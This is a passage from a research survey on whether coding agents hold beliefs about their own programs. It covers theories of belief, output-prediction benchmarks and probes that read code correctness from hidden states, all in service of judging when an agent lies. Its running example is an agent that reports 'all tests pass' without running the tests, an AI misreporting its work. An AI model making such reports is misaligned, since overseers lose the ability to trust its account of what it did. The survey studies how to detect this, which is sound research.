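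Not every theory of belief supports the argument. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that on Schwitzgebel's theory, an agent without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer, because his stereotypes for belief include conscious experiences such as feeling surprise. Functionalists who define belief by the details of human psychology might also deny that language agents have beliefs, because the agents work so differently from people. Nor does a coding agent believe every sentence in its record, which also contains the user's guesses and outdated code comments. Whether a sentence is a belief must therefore depend on how the agent uses it.

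#### The sceptics' case

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) rejects the common argument that language models have no beliefs because they only predict the next piece of text. It replies that this argument confuses the goal a system is trained for with how the system reaches it. Evolution selects for reproductive success, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Similarly, a model could track the truth because that helps it predict text. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes the related complaint that arguments meant to debunk the minds of language models tend to be circular.

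Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, consider a better argument, that although models represent the world, these representations are not beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining, falsely, that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state succeeds if it helps predict the text. A false but simpler picture of the world would be preferable to a true one if it predicted the text better. So, on this argument, truth is not the standard for these states, and they are not beliefs.

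Hofweber and colleagues accept this for models that have only had this first stage of training. But developers usually then train a model on human feedback, which can reward truthful answers, and truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for. They mention that this reply has a weakness, because human raters reward what they think is true.

Training on code can avoid this weak point, because developers can automatically run the model's programs and reward those that pass their tests. But a model could become good at writing working programs without forming any accurate state about whether a given program works. For truth to be the standard for such states, developers would also have to reward correct statements about programs.

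#### A number for every question

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to calculate how strongly a model believes something. Ask the model whether the proposition $p$ is the case. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability it gives to replies that agree, such as "yes" or "indeed", and $ds(p)$ the total for replies that disagree. The model's degree of belief is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

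Only replies that answer the question count toward a model's degree of belief. If the model agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its degree of belief is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The formula works for any proposition that can be phrased as a question, including "`slow` returns 12", provided the model gives some probability to agreeing or disagreeing. It would supply the degree of belief that Krauss's condition requires and that an agent with no view seemed to lack. But the number measures how the model would answer if asked, and a person who has never thought about 112 would also answer correctly if asked. So the formula doesn't distinguish a belief from a disposition to believe. Hofweber and colleagues note that it also fails for models that lie. Every method that relies on asking has the problem that the question may create a new belief rather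 than bring out an existing one.

#### Are models consistent enough?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts a definition of belief like Dennett's, but argues that models' beliefs are unstable and depend on context far more than those of people or animals. A change in the prompt can easily alter them, and a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

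In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how consistent models are, using 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave the model 16 prompts per case, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief about the case, and used it to predict the rest of the answers.

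For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every pair of answers is in the right order. Scores for weaker models were much lower. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, similarly found that larger models passed its checks for consistent beliefs more often. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with a formal theory of probability and found little exact coherence, but people don't obey the laws of probability exactly either.

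In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. This suggests that the models often had no settled degree of belief before reasoning and could form any of several, depending on how the reasoning went. However, the cases were matters of judgment, whereas a competent model reasoning about a short program should reach the same answer nearly every time.

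Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. According to *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), scientists who ascribe degrees of confidence to models mean it literally, so if models have none, every such statement is mistaken. Chalmers suggests avoiding the dispute by speaking of generalized attitudes that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat's representation of the temperature and its target. For the coding agent, the question would then be whether it contained a state that represented the program as failing and helped determine what it wrote. A sceptic about machine minds can accept that question, and it is close to what people want to know when they ask whether the agent lied.

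### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for such an internal state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. They prefer to look inside the model because its behavior offers too little evidence, since models, they say, only produce text and don't make long-term plans. That description is less true of today's coding agents, which may take hundreds of actions in a session, but an agent's behavior can still leave unclear what it believed about one function.

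#### Accuracy

The state must be right about most questions that the model should be able to answer. We attribute beliefs to a model to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain it. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require accuracy on unsettled matters such as string theory. For code, a fair test would use programs like `quick`, and errors about `slow` would matter little.

A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states, can score well without detecting truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test data. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to tell true sentences from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Similarly, working programs may look more familiar than faulty ones, so a probe could score well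 on code by detecting familiarity. A good check would be to test the probe on pairs like the two versions of `solution`, which differ only in whether the loop starts from 0 or 1.

#### Coherence

Coherent states don't contradict each other, don't change when someone rewords a sentence, and roughly obey the laws of probability. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer's confidence in the two answers adds up to 1. Likewise, `slow` must return a whole number from 0 to 16, so a model's confidence in these 17 results should add up to 1. A model that gave each result 1/17 would pass this test perfectly, even though its confidence wouldn't favor the correct result.

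Coherence is also a demanding standard for beliefs about code that nobody has examined. An agent may represent every line of the faulty program correctly and still represent the whole program as passing, because it has never worked out what the lines do together. People make the same mistake with their own programs, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about them, so this kind of incoherence is weak evidence against belief. A model that treated "the program passes the test" and "the program does not fail the test" as separate questions would provide stronger evidence.

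#### Uniformity

Researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whatever the subject. If a single pattern in the hidden states marks truth for sentences about cities and about numbers, it should also do so for the claim that `solution([5, 8, 7, 1])` returns 12. Researchers could then find the pattern using known facts and apply it to a program that nobody has run. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against this uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the pattern can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

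They describe this criterion as partly practical, since better tools might reveal a uniformity that current ones miss. A state that researchers can find only with a method made for code could therefore still be a belief. But that claim needs more evidence, because the method may have found something narrower, such as how tidy the code is.

#### Use

An internal state counts as a belief only if the model uses it as a believer would, to help decide what to write or do. Researchers can test this by changing the state. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers make the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, the model was probably using that representation. Marks and Tegmark carried out interventions like this on models judging whether statements were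 true. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adapts the criterion to outward behavior by comparing the beliefs a model reports in one conversation with its decisions in another.

Suppose an agent writes "all tests pass" without running the tests. Researchers could look for an internal state that seems to represent the program as passing and switch it to failing. If the agent then went back to debugging, or no longer wrote "all tests pass", the report depended on something like a belief about the program. If it wrote the same sentence either way, that state did not guide the report, even if it distinguished working programs from faulty ones. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate this difference between information and belief with tracks in the snow, which carry information about which animals have passed, although the snow doesn't know anything about animals.

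## Can a language model work out what a program does without running it?

Programmers can read code and work out its output in their heads. Language models can sometimes do this too, so an agent that skips the test runner may still find out what its program does. Whether a model succeeds depends on how long the program runs and, above all, on whether the model writes out its reasoning.

### Three ways to arrive at an output

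People who say that a model "simulated" a program may mean any of three things:

- Written tracing: the model writes down the program's steps and the values of its variables until it reaches the output.
- Internal computation: the network works out some or all of the steps in its hidden states while it reads or writes the code, and none of this appears in the text.
- Recognition: the model identifies the program as a familiar one and gives the output that such a program normally has.

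Written tracing and internal computation are both simulation, because the program's own steps determine the answer. A model can also answer without simulation, by recognizing what the program resembles. Recognition is fast and often right, but it is likely to fail on a program that looks right and contains a small fault.

The faulty version of `solution` is such a program. A written trace of its run on [5, 8, 7, 1] looks like this:

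| Position `i` | Entry | Odd? | `total` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 1 |

The program returns 1. A model that based its prediction on the function's purpose would predict 12, so the prediction for this input shows whether the model accounted for the fault.

On the input [3, 3], the faulty program returns the correct answer. Its loop visits only position 1, finds a 3 and returns 3. Position 0 also holds a 3, so skipping it doesn't change the result. A model would predict 3 whether it traced the faulty program or mistook it for the correct one.

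More generally, let $A$ be the sum of the odd numbers at even positions and $B$ the sum of the odd numbers at odd positions. The correct program returns $A$ and the faulty one returns $B$, so every list with $A = B$ hides the fault. Lists of two, four or six 3s all hide it, but a list of three 3s reveals it, because the correct program returns 6 and the faulty one returns 3. Even many correct predictions are therefore weak evidence if the inputs are badly chosen.

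In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether models could still predict a function's output when its input changed. They took 684 short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark that supplies one input per function, and made ten new inputs for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted 99 percent of the original outputs but only about 80 percent of the new ones, and it predicted all ten new outputs correctly for 56 percent of the functions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro predicted 99 percent of both the original and the new outputs, and all ten new outputs for 97 percent of the functions.

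Renaming only the variables lowered GPT-5.2's score on the original inputs by 23 points. This doesn't change the program's steps but removes clues to its purpose, so GPT-5.2 was probably relying on such clues or on familiarity with the benchmark. Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings, and the two models may differ in how much they reason by default, which could explain some of the gap between them.

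### Why one pass through the network has a limit

To produce each piece of text, a model passes its input once through a fixed number of layers, $L$. It calculates the hidden state at position $i$ in one layer from the hidden states of the layer below, at that position and all earlier ones:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = F_{l+1}\left(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_i^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $F_{l+1}$ is the calculation that layer $l+1$ performs. A layer can do many things at once, such as checking whether each number in a list is odd. But it can't use its own results, which become available only to the next layer. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, and a layer can perform only a few such steps, the number of layers limits how many steps the calculation can have. A longer input doesn't remove the limit, because later positions also get information from earlier ones only through the layer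 below.

Written reasoning removes the limit that a model's fixed number of layers places on a calculation. Once the model has written "x = 13", that text is part of the input, and the next pass can start from 13 at the bottom layer. Each intermediate result it writes down gives it another full set of layers for the rest of the calculation.

The thousand rounds of `slow` are far too many for a network with a few dozen layers to work through one by one. But a shortcut may need fewer steps. Applying the rule for one round to its own result gives a rule for two rounds, and repeating this doubles the number of rounds each time:

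| Rounds | Rule (keeping the remainder after division by 17) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $3x + 1$ |
| 2 | $9x + 4$ |
| 4 | $13x + 6$ |
| 8 | $16x + 16$ |
| 16 | $x$ |

The values repeat every 16 rounds, so only the last 8 of the 1,000 matter. Starting from 4, these give $16 \cdot 4 + 16 = 80$, which leaves remainder 12. This method takes four doublings instead of 1,000 rounds. A network that had learned it could perhaps carry it out in one pass, but many loops have no such shortcut.

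### What researchers have found inside the network

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, found early evidence that a model can keep track of what a program does while writing it. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 programs that steer a robot around an 8 by 8 grid. Before each program, the training text showed five pairs of grids, each pair giving the state before and after the run, but never the states in between. The trained model then wrote new programs, one command at a time. Jin and Rinard used probes to read from its hidden states where the robot would be after each command, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. Their most powerful probe scored 82.3 percent on a combined measure of the three.

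Jin and Rinard tested whether the hidden states contained only a list of the commands so far, from which the probe had learned to work out the robot's position. They changed the meanings of the commands, for example by making "turn right" move the robot forward. They then ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to find the new robot states in the old hidden states. If the hidden states contained only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones. Instead, the score fell from 82.3 to 76.1 percent, and for a simpler probe from 79.1 to 66.7 percent. The hidden states therefore contained some information about what the commands actually do.

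The evidence that the model also computed future states is weaker. The best probe predicted the robot's state one command ahead with a score of 79.2 percent, but someone who knew the current state and assumed it would not change would score 83.9 percent. Two commands ahead, the probe did slightly better than that assumption, scoring 77.3 percent against 75.6 percent. The programs had no loops or conditions, and the model was given the final grids before it wrote anything. The experiment shows that a network can compute program states without writing them down, but a coding agent's task is very different.

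By contrast, *Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that large models track a program's state by exploiting statistical patterns in the code they have seen, without any genuine internal simulation. But how a model learned an ability doesn't show how the ability works. Jin and Rinard's model also learned only from patterns in text, and it still came to represent the robot's states. The argument in *Thinking Machines* is stronger when a large model has seen many similar programs, because the model can then get most of its right answers by recognizing familiar code.

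Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied how an answer forms within a single pass. They wrote 24,300 short Python programs whose output is a single digit and tested 16 models, mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model from 2024. At every layer, they checked whether a probe could read the correct digit from the hidden state and whether the model itself could use that state. To test the second, they moved the state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code and let the remaining layers finish.

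In the main model, the probe could read the digit on average 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of about 38 percent of the network's depth. When programs contained functions that called other functions, the model formed a usable answer and output it in 61.1 percent of cases with one level of calls, but in only 2.5 percent with three. The probe could still read the digit at about the same layer when there were more levels, but fewer answers became usable by the final layer.

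This fits the idea that depth limits internal computation, although a small model's other weaknesses could contribute. Chen, Guo and colleagues also found that the model did better on a loop than on the same steps written out one after another. A procedure that carried out each step in turn would do equally well on both.

Language models can compute some facts about a run internally more easily than others. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) describes models trained on records of real program runs. They predicted the next line correctly 99.5 percent of the time when moving one line at a time. When they had to jump several lines ahead, their accuracy fell to 95.1 percent, and the values of variables and the results of functions became harder to predict. A model may therefore be able to predict which part of the code will run without being able to predict what the code will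 return.

### Output prediction with and without reasoning

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, give a recent measure of what models can do without running code. They built 400 cases from 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contests, and gave the models no tools. Each case asks for the output on an input that leads to a short run and on one that leads to a longer run. It also asks for the values of certain variables at two points in the longer run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored as follows, in percent of the answers it completed:

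| What the model had to predict | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0 | 46.2 |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0 | 32.9 |
| Variables partway through a loop | 65.5 | 7.8 |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5 | 12.6 |

Reasoning also made a large difference for other models. Across all four tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 63.8 percent with high reasoning and 8.6 percent with none, as one would expect if a single pass can hold only a short chain of steps. However, companies define their reasoning settings differently.

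With minimal reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol still predicted almost half of the shorter runs correctly. It probably got some of these right through recognition. On the longer runs, it gave the right final output about four times as often as it gave the right values for variables partway through. A model that simulated the run step by step would have to compute those values first. The comparison is imperfect because the questions about variables can ask for several values at once. Chen, Bucur and colleagues point out that a model could also derive a formula for the result, and that accuracy alone can't show which method it used.

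Code from a real library was much harder. Thirty of the cases use a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, and no other model or setting answered any. This is only one routine, but code in real projects may be more like it than like `solution`.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, reversed the problem by showing a model the exact path a run had taken through a program and asking for an input that would produce it. The average path contained 233 statements, 103 of which were branch points, where the program chooses what to do next. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 65.6 percent of the problems.

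On paths with fewer than 10 branch points, models that weren't trained to reason at length did about as well as those that were. On paths with more than 30, the models without that training scored below 40 percent, while the best reasoning models stayed above 60 percent up to about 50 branch points. Beyond that, the reasoning models mostly fell below 40 percent too. Newer models would probably do better, but the pattern suggests that written reasoning lets a model handle longer runs, up to a limit.

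### Can models predict what their own code does?

A model can write a working program and still mispredict what it returns. In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) tested this with five models and two sets of programming problems. They kept only problems that all five models had solved, then asked each model to reason through its own program and predict the output for every test. A model got credit for a program only if every prediction was right. On the easier HumanEval problems, scores ranged from 55.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 97.4 percent for o1 with high reasoning effort. On harder contest problems, the same two models scored 42.1 and 64.0 percent.

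A model can write a correct program without being able to reliably predict what it returns. Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite a result consistent with this. When Meta added records of program runs to the training of a small version of its Code World Model, the share of outputs it predicted correctly rose from 44.6 to 73.9 percent, but its success rate on real software tasks hardly changed, going from 18.6 to 18.4 percent. An agent may not need to simulate much to complete such tasks, especially if it can run the code.

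Gao and colleagues tested only programs that worked. An agent's false report is about a faulty program, so predicting the intended output would give the wrong answer. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues included faulty programs in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026). They recorded real runs of about 30 million Python functions, had a language model describe the runs in ordinary language, and trained models on these descriptions. They then rewarded the models for correctly predicting the outputs of contest programs. After training, the full-size Code World Model correctly predicted the outputs of its own programs 80.2 percent of the time on one set of problems, compared with 57.7 percent for the version Meta had released. On another set, the figures were 86.5 and 68.6 percent.

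The trained model could also use its predictions to fix its own programs. Maimon and colleagues let it simulate its program on the tests printed in the problem, then decide whether to submit the program or change it. It repaired about half of the programs that had failed those tests and rarely broke one that had passed. But the released Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, which did not have the extra training, both solved fewer problems with this procedure than without it. They often predicted the wrong output and ignored the feedback.

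Without such a procedure, models often fail to check their programs against tests they can see. On one set of problems, about 44 percent of Qwen3-32B's programs failed the tests printed in the problem. The coding agent in the running example also had the test in its project, but its program fails that test.

Models may also be slow to consider that a program could fail. Spiess and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 programs that crash on certain inputs. With the benchmark's usual prompt, which asks for an output value and doesn't mention crashes, the model predicted the right error only 15 percent of the time. When they changed the prompt to mention errors and added an example, it was right 81 percent of the time. The original wording partly explains the low score, but the model could predict most of the crashes and usually didn't until the prompt mentioned errors.

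### How written traces go wrong

A written trace in the transcript shows that the model worked through the program, but the trace may contain mistakes. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models trace 427 programs on 12 inputs each. The models were right in 85 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the kind of input. Six researchers then examined the failed traces and sorted the errors into nine types.

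Calculation mistakes were the most common. In one trace, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8, which made all the later values that depended on it wrong. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet assumed that a loop would run even though its starting value was already past its end. Sometimes a model reasoned correctly but reported the wrong answer, as when Gemini built up the text "aaayyyaba" and then gave "aaayyyaab".

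If an agent makes a mistake while tracing its program and wrongly concludes that the test passes, anyone who reads the trace can find the mistaken step. The agent's false claim then has a visible basis, as an honest error does.

### What a missing trace shows

If a transcript contains everything the agent wrote but no step-by-step trace of the program's execution, the agent didn't simulate the program in writing. Many published transcripts don't include the agent's full reasoning, so they can't support this conclusion.

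The network may still compute the result internally. On [5, 8, 7, 1], the faulty program makes two trips through its loop and does one addition, which a current model could plausibly work out in a single forward pass. For a long loop, or for functions that call other functions across a large project, the network is much less likely to have computed the final result. It may still have computed parts of the run, such as which branch the program takes, without having any information about whether the test passes.

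Almost all of these studies asked the model for a program's output or other facts about its run. Nobody asked the coding agent what `solution` returns for [5, 8, 7, 1]. A model may be able to work something out when asked without having done so while writing a report. Jin and Rinard's model did compute states that nobody had asked for, but the grids in its input made those states useful for choosing the next command. An agent summarizing its work as it finishes may have no similar use for the output of one test.

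Recognition doesn't require a trace either, and it would lead the agent to expect 12, the output needed to pass the test. An agent can also have some information about whether its code works without predicting any output. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) used agents' hidden states to predict, better than chance, whether the current code would pass its tests.

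## Do models carry a signal of whether their own code is correct?

Several research teams have trained probes on the hidden states of models that read or write code, and most of these probes predict better than chance whether the code passes its tests. But such a probe may only be detecting that the task is hard or that the code looks unusual, and a model could represent either without believing that this particular program fails its tests.

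### How to build a correctness direction

The simplest probe is a direction in the space of hidden states. To find one, researchers collect pairs of programs for the same tasks, one that passes the tests and one that fails. They give each program to the model together with its task and record the hidden state at some layer $l$. Then they average the hidden states of the correct programs, average those of the incorrect ones, and subtract:

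$$v^{(l)} = \bar{a}_{+}^{(l)} - \bar{a}_{-}^{(l)}.$$

The result, $v^{(l)}$, is a list of numbers as long as a hidden state. It points from the average failing program toward the average passing one. A new program $x$ with hidden state $h^{(l)}(x)$ gets a score for how far it lies in that direction:

$$s(x) = \frac{\langle h^{(l)}(x),\, v^{(l)} \rangle}{\lVert v^{(l)} \rVert}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the length of $v^{(l)}$. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 2) for correct programs and (1, 6) for incorrect ones. Then $v^{(l)}$ is (3, −4), with length 5. A program at (3, 1) scores (9 − 4)/5 = 1, and a program at (2, 3) scores (6 − 12)/5 = −1.2, so the method ranks the first one higher. The score can rank programs, but it has no fixed threshold above which a program counts as correct.

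The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two groups. If the failing programs also tend to be longer, $v$ reflects length as well as correctness, and a long program that works will get too low a score.

### Picking the right program from four

In the 2025 study that supplied the faulty `solution`, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tested this idea on four small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights each. They used a variant of the formula above that takes the direction in which the differences within pairs varied most. Each test compared the benchmark's reference solution with three failing attempts by other models. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that call external libraries, the correct program scored highest in 50 to 56 percent of cases, compared with about 25 percent by chance. Asking the models how confident they were in each program picked out the correct one in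 at most 41 percent of cases. On the running example, CodeLlama gave the faulty program a higher probability than the reference solution, while the direction ranked them correctly.

The program to which the model gave the highest probability was correct in only 5 to 6 percent of BigCodeBench tasks, far below chance. This means the reference solutions differ from the failing attempts in more than correctness. Language models wrote all the failing attempts, and such text is probably easier for other models to predict. A direction built from these pairs could therefore partly separate reference solutions from typical model output.

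A second experiment removed that difference by having each model write ten programs per task and ranking those, which is also closer to an agent judging its own work. With a direction built from BigCodeBench pairs, the top-ranked program was correct less often than a random pick for all four models, although the gaps were only a few tasks each. On HumanEval, the equivalent direction beat a random pick for two models, tied for one and lost for one. Directions built from other data sometimes did better. The success with four candidates is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell its own correct programs from its incorrect ones.

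In the 2026 follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues tried 576 combinations of method, data and model on the four-candidate test. The mean-difference formula beat the older method on both benchmarks. Its best setting on BigCodeBench averaged the hidden states over the whole program and used a prompt that didn't mention correctness. With that setting, it found the right program in 71 to 77 percent of tasks, depending on the model. On HumanEval, reading only the last position worked better. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) found in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* that the best position also varies between models. It was the end of the whole reply for two of their three models and the end of the code for the third.

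The source of the pairs mattered more. Averaged over all settings, the right choice came out on top in these shares of tasks, in percent:

| Source of the pairs that set the direction | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 52 | 50 |
| MBPP+, a set of beginner problems | 35 | 43 |
| Tasks invented by a language model | 22 | 42 |

A direction derived from invented tasks did no better than guessing on BigCodeBench, so it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of uniformity across subjects. The HumanEval results come closer to meeting that criterion.

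#### Pairs that differ only in the bug

A natural remedy is to use pairs that differ only in the fault, like the two versions of `solution` that start their loops from 0 and from 1. Ribeiro and colleagues made thousands of such pairs by making small edits to correct programs, such as changing a constant or deleting a statement, and keeping the edited versions that failed their tests. The new direction distinguished unseen originals from their faulty copies 83.3 percent of the time on BigCodeBench and 71.6 percent on HumanEval.

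A direction derived from pairs of solutions and damaged copies did not help choose among real candidates. On BigCodeBench it found the right program in 19.6 percent of tasks, compared with 56.7 percent for directions from ordinary pairs. On HumanEval the figures were 47.6 and 52.8 percent. Adding pairs with renamed variables and other harmless rewrites barely changed the results. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognizing a damaged copy of a solution and judging an independent attempt are different abilities.

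The new direction may detect how natural the code looks. It would then separate damaged copies from their originals, because the damage often makes code look odd, but fail on BigCodeBench's real candidates, where the wrong programs were the more predictable text. This can't fully explain the results, because the direction scored well above chance on HumanEval.

### Predicting success before any code exists

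Most other studies in this area report the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Suppose three passing programs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failing ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The passing program scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one pass and one failure, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

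*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 444 programming tasks. The model attempted each task once and solved about 40 percent. A probe on its hidden states, taken after it read each task but before it wrote anything, predicted with an AUC of 0.881 which tasks it would solve.

Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore estimated how each number in the hidden state changes with prompt length and subtracted that part. The AUC fell only to 0.842, so the probe was detecting more than length. However, Di Cicco did not control for other signs of difficulty.

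This signal can't be about the faults of one particular program, because the network computes the hidden state from the prompt alone. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model given the odd-numbers task twice might write the correct loop once and the faulty loop once. Its hidden state before writing would be the same both times, and no probe could use it to tell which attempt would fail.

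A model might already have settled on an approach at that point, and a misreading of the task could lead it to write the same faulty program every time. Its hidden state would then contain the cause of the failure, but the model need not believe that anything is wrong, just as a person who has misread "even positions" can make a mistake without suspecting it.

#### Difficulty or self-knowledge?

A probe of this kind may be measuring how hard the task is for anyone, or how likely this model is to succeed at it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues found evidence for both, using competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted the human ratings very well and the model's own success rate less well. Still, a probe trained on the model's results predicted those results better than the human ratings did, which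 suggests that the hidden states contain some information about what is hard for that model.

On programming tasks, the probes reached an AUC of up to 0.91 in predicting whether at least one of five attempts would pass. A classifier given only the task's word frequencies reached up to 0.86, so most of what the probes detected could be predicted from the wording of the task. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) is somewhat more favorable to probes, because its difficulty probe kept some of its predictive power after controls for prompt length and topic.

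Predicting one model's failures from another model's hidden states is a good way to separate self-knowledge from general difficulty. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) applies this control to models that answer questions about images. Probes on other models predicted a model's weaknesses nearly as well as probes on the model itself, and the small remaining advantage could have been chance. The same may be true of code, but results from images can't show whether it is.

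Even a general estimate of difficulty could matter for whether an agent lies. Suppose the agent represents the task as one it gets right 30 percent of the time. If it applies that estimate to the program it has just written, it is 30 percent confident that the program works. It could then meet Krauss's condition for lying, or the condition that a liar thinks the statement more likely false than true, without examining any of the code. People form beliefs this way too, as when a student expects to have failed an exam because it was hard. But if the agent doesn't apply the estimate to its program, it has only a disposition to doubt that the program works.

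Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the early signal weakens when models reason at length. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, the AUC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, although the model solved more problems. When a model reasons longer, its success depends more on what happens during the reasoning, which a hidden state recorded beforehand can't reflect.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

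Researchers have to compare passing and failing attempts by the same model at the same task to find out whether a signal concerns the program, because task difficulty is then the same for both and can't explain a difference in score. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how misleading a test without this control can be. An agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that doesn't examine the attempts assigns a 10 percent risk of failure to every run of the first task and a 90 percent risk to every run of the second.

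Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 of them, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair wrongly, and the other 18 are ties, which count half. The AUC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9. Within either task the AUC is 0.5, because the predictor gives every run of a task the same score. On a large collection of real coding sessions, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 across tasks and 0.5 within them.

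Silva and colleagues recorded 22,714 sessions of two coding agents, built on open models, working on real projects. Their probes predicted whether the current version of the code would pass its tests with an AUC of up to 0.83. The probes also predicted the results of later edits somewhat better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, and probes trained on shuffled labels had an AUC of 0.5.

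Silva and colleagues kept each task's sessions together when they split the data, so the probes could not memorize tasks. But they calculated the AUC across tasks, so a probe could still score well by recognizing hard ones. A probe could also detect printed test results, because the agents could run tests during a session and the output would then be part of the model's input. This could not happen in sessions where the agent never ran a test. The code also fails its tests at the start of a session, so a probe could gain by detecting whether the agent had made its fix yet.

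Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained new probes on sessions from this collection and compared runs of the same task. After one to ten turns, the probes predicted the final outcome with an average AUC of 0.509 for one agent and 0.513 for the other. For one of the agents, the data ruled out a true AUC above about 0.55. Bulut had found a similar collapse for probes on models' reasoning when comparing runs within a single problem.

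The two results are compatible because the studies addressed different questions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether early hidden states predict how a session ends, and by the tenth turn an agent may not have written its final code. Silva and colleagues looked at the code as it stood. Neither group compared finished programs for the same task just before the agent's report, which is the comparison most relevant to reports about code the agent hasn't run. There is some reason to expect a better result from that comparison, because predictions from the agents' visible behavior improved as sessions went on, reaching 0.656 within a task when the whole session was available.

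Outside code, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an encouraging result for a model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. A probe on the model's hidden states predicted whether an answer would be right from the first 48 pieces of text in the reasoning, before the model had stated any answer. Its AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. A language model trained to judge the visible text did about as well across questions, so the text also contained this information. But some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, which the question's difficulty can't explain.

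#### Finished code

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of a signal about finished programs in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. They studied diffusion language models, which start from partly blank text and fill it in over several rounds, so much of the program can still change while the model works. They compared passing attempts only with failing attempts at the same problem. In six models, the best layer distinguished the two with AUCs from about 0.68 to 0.82.

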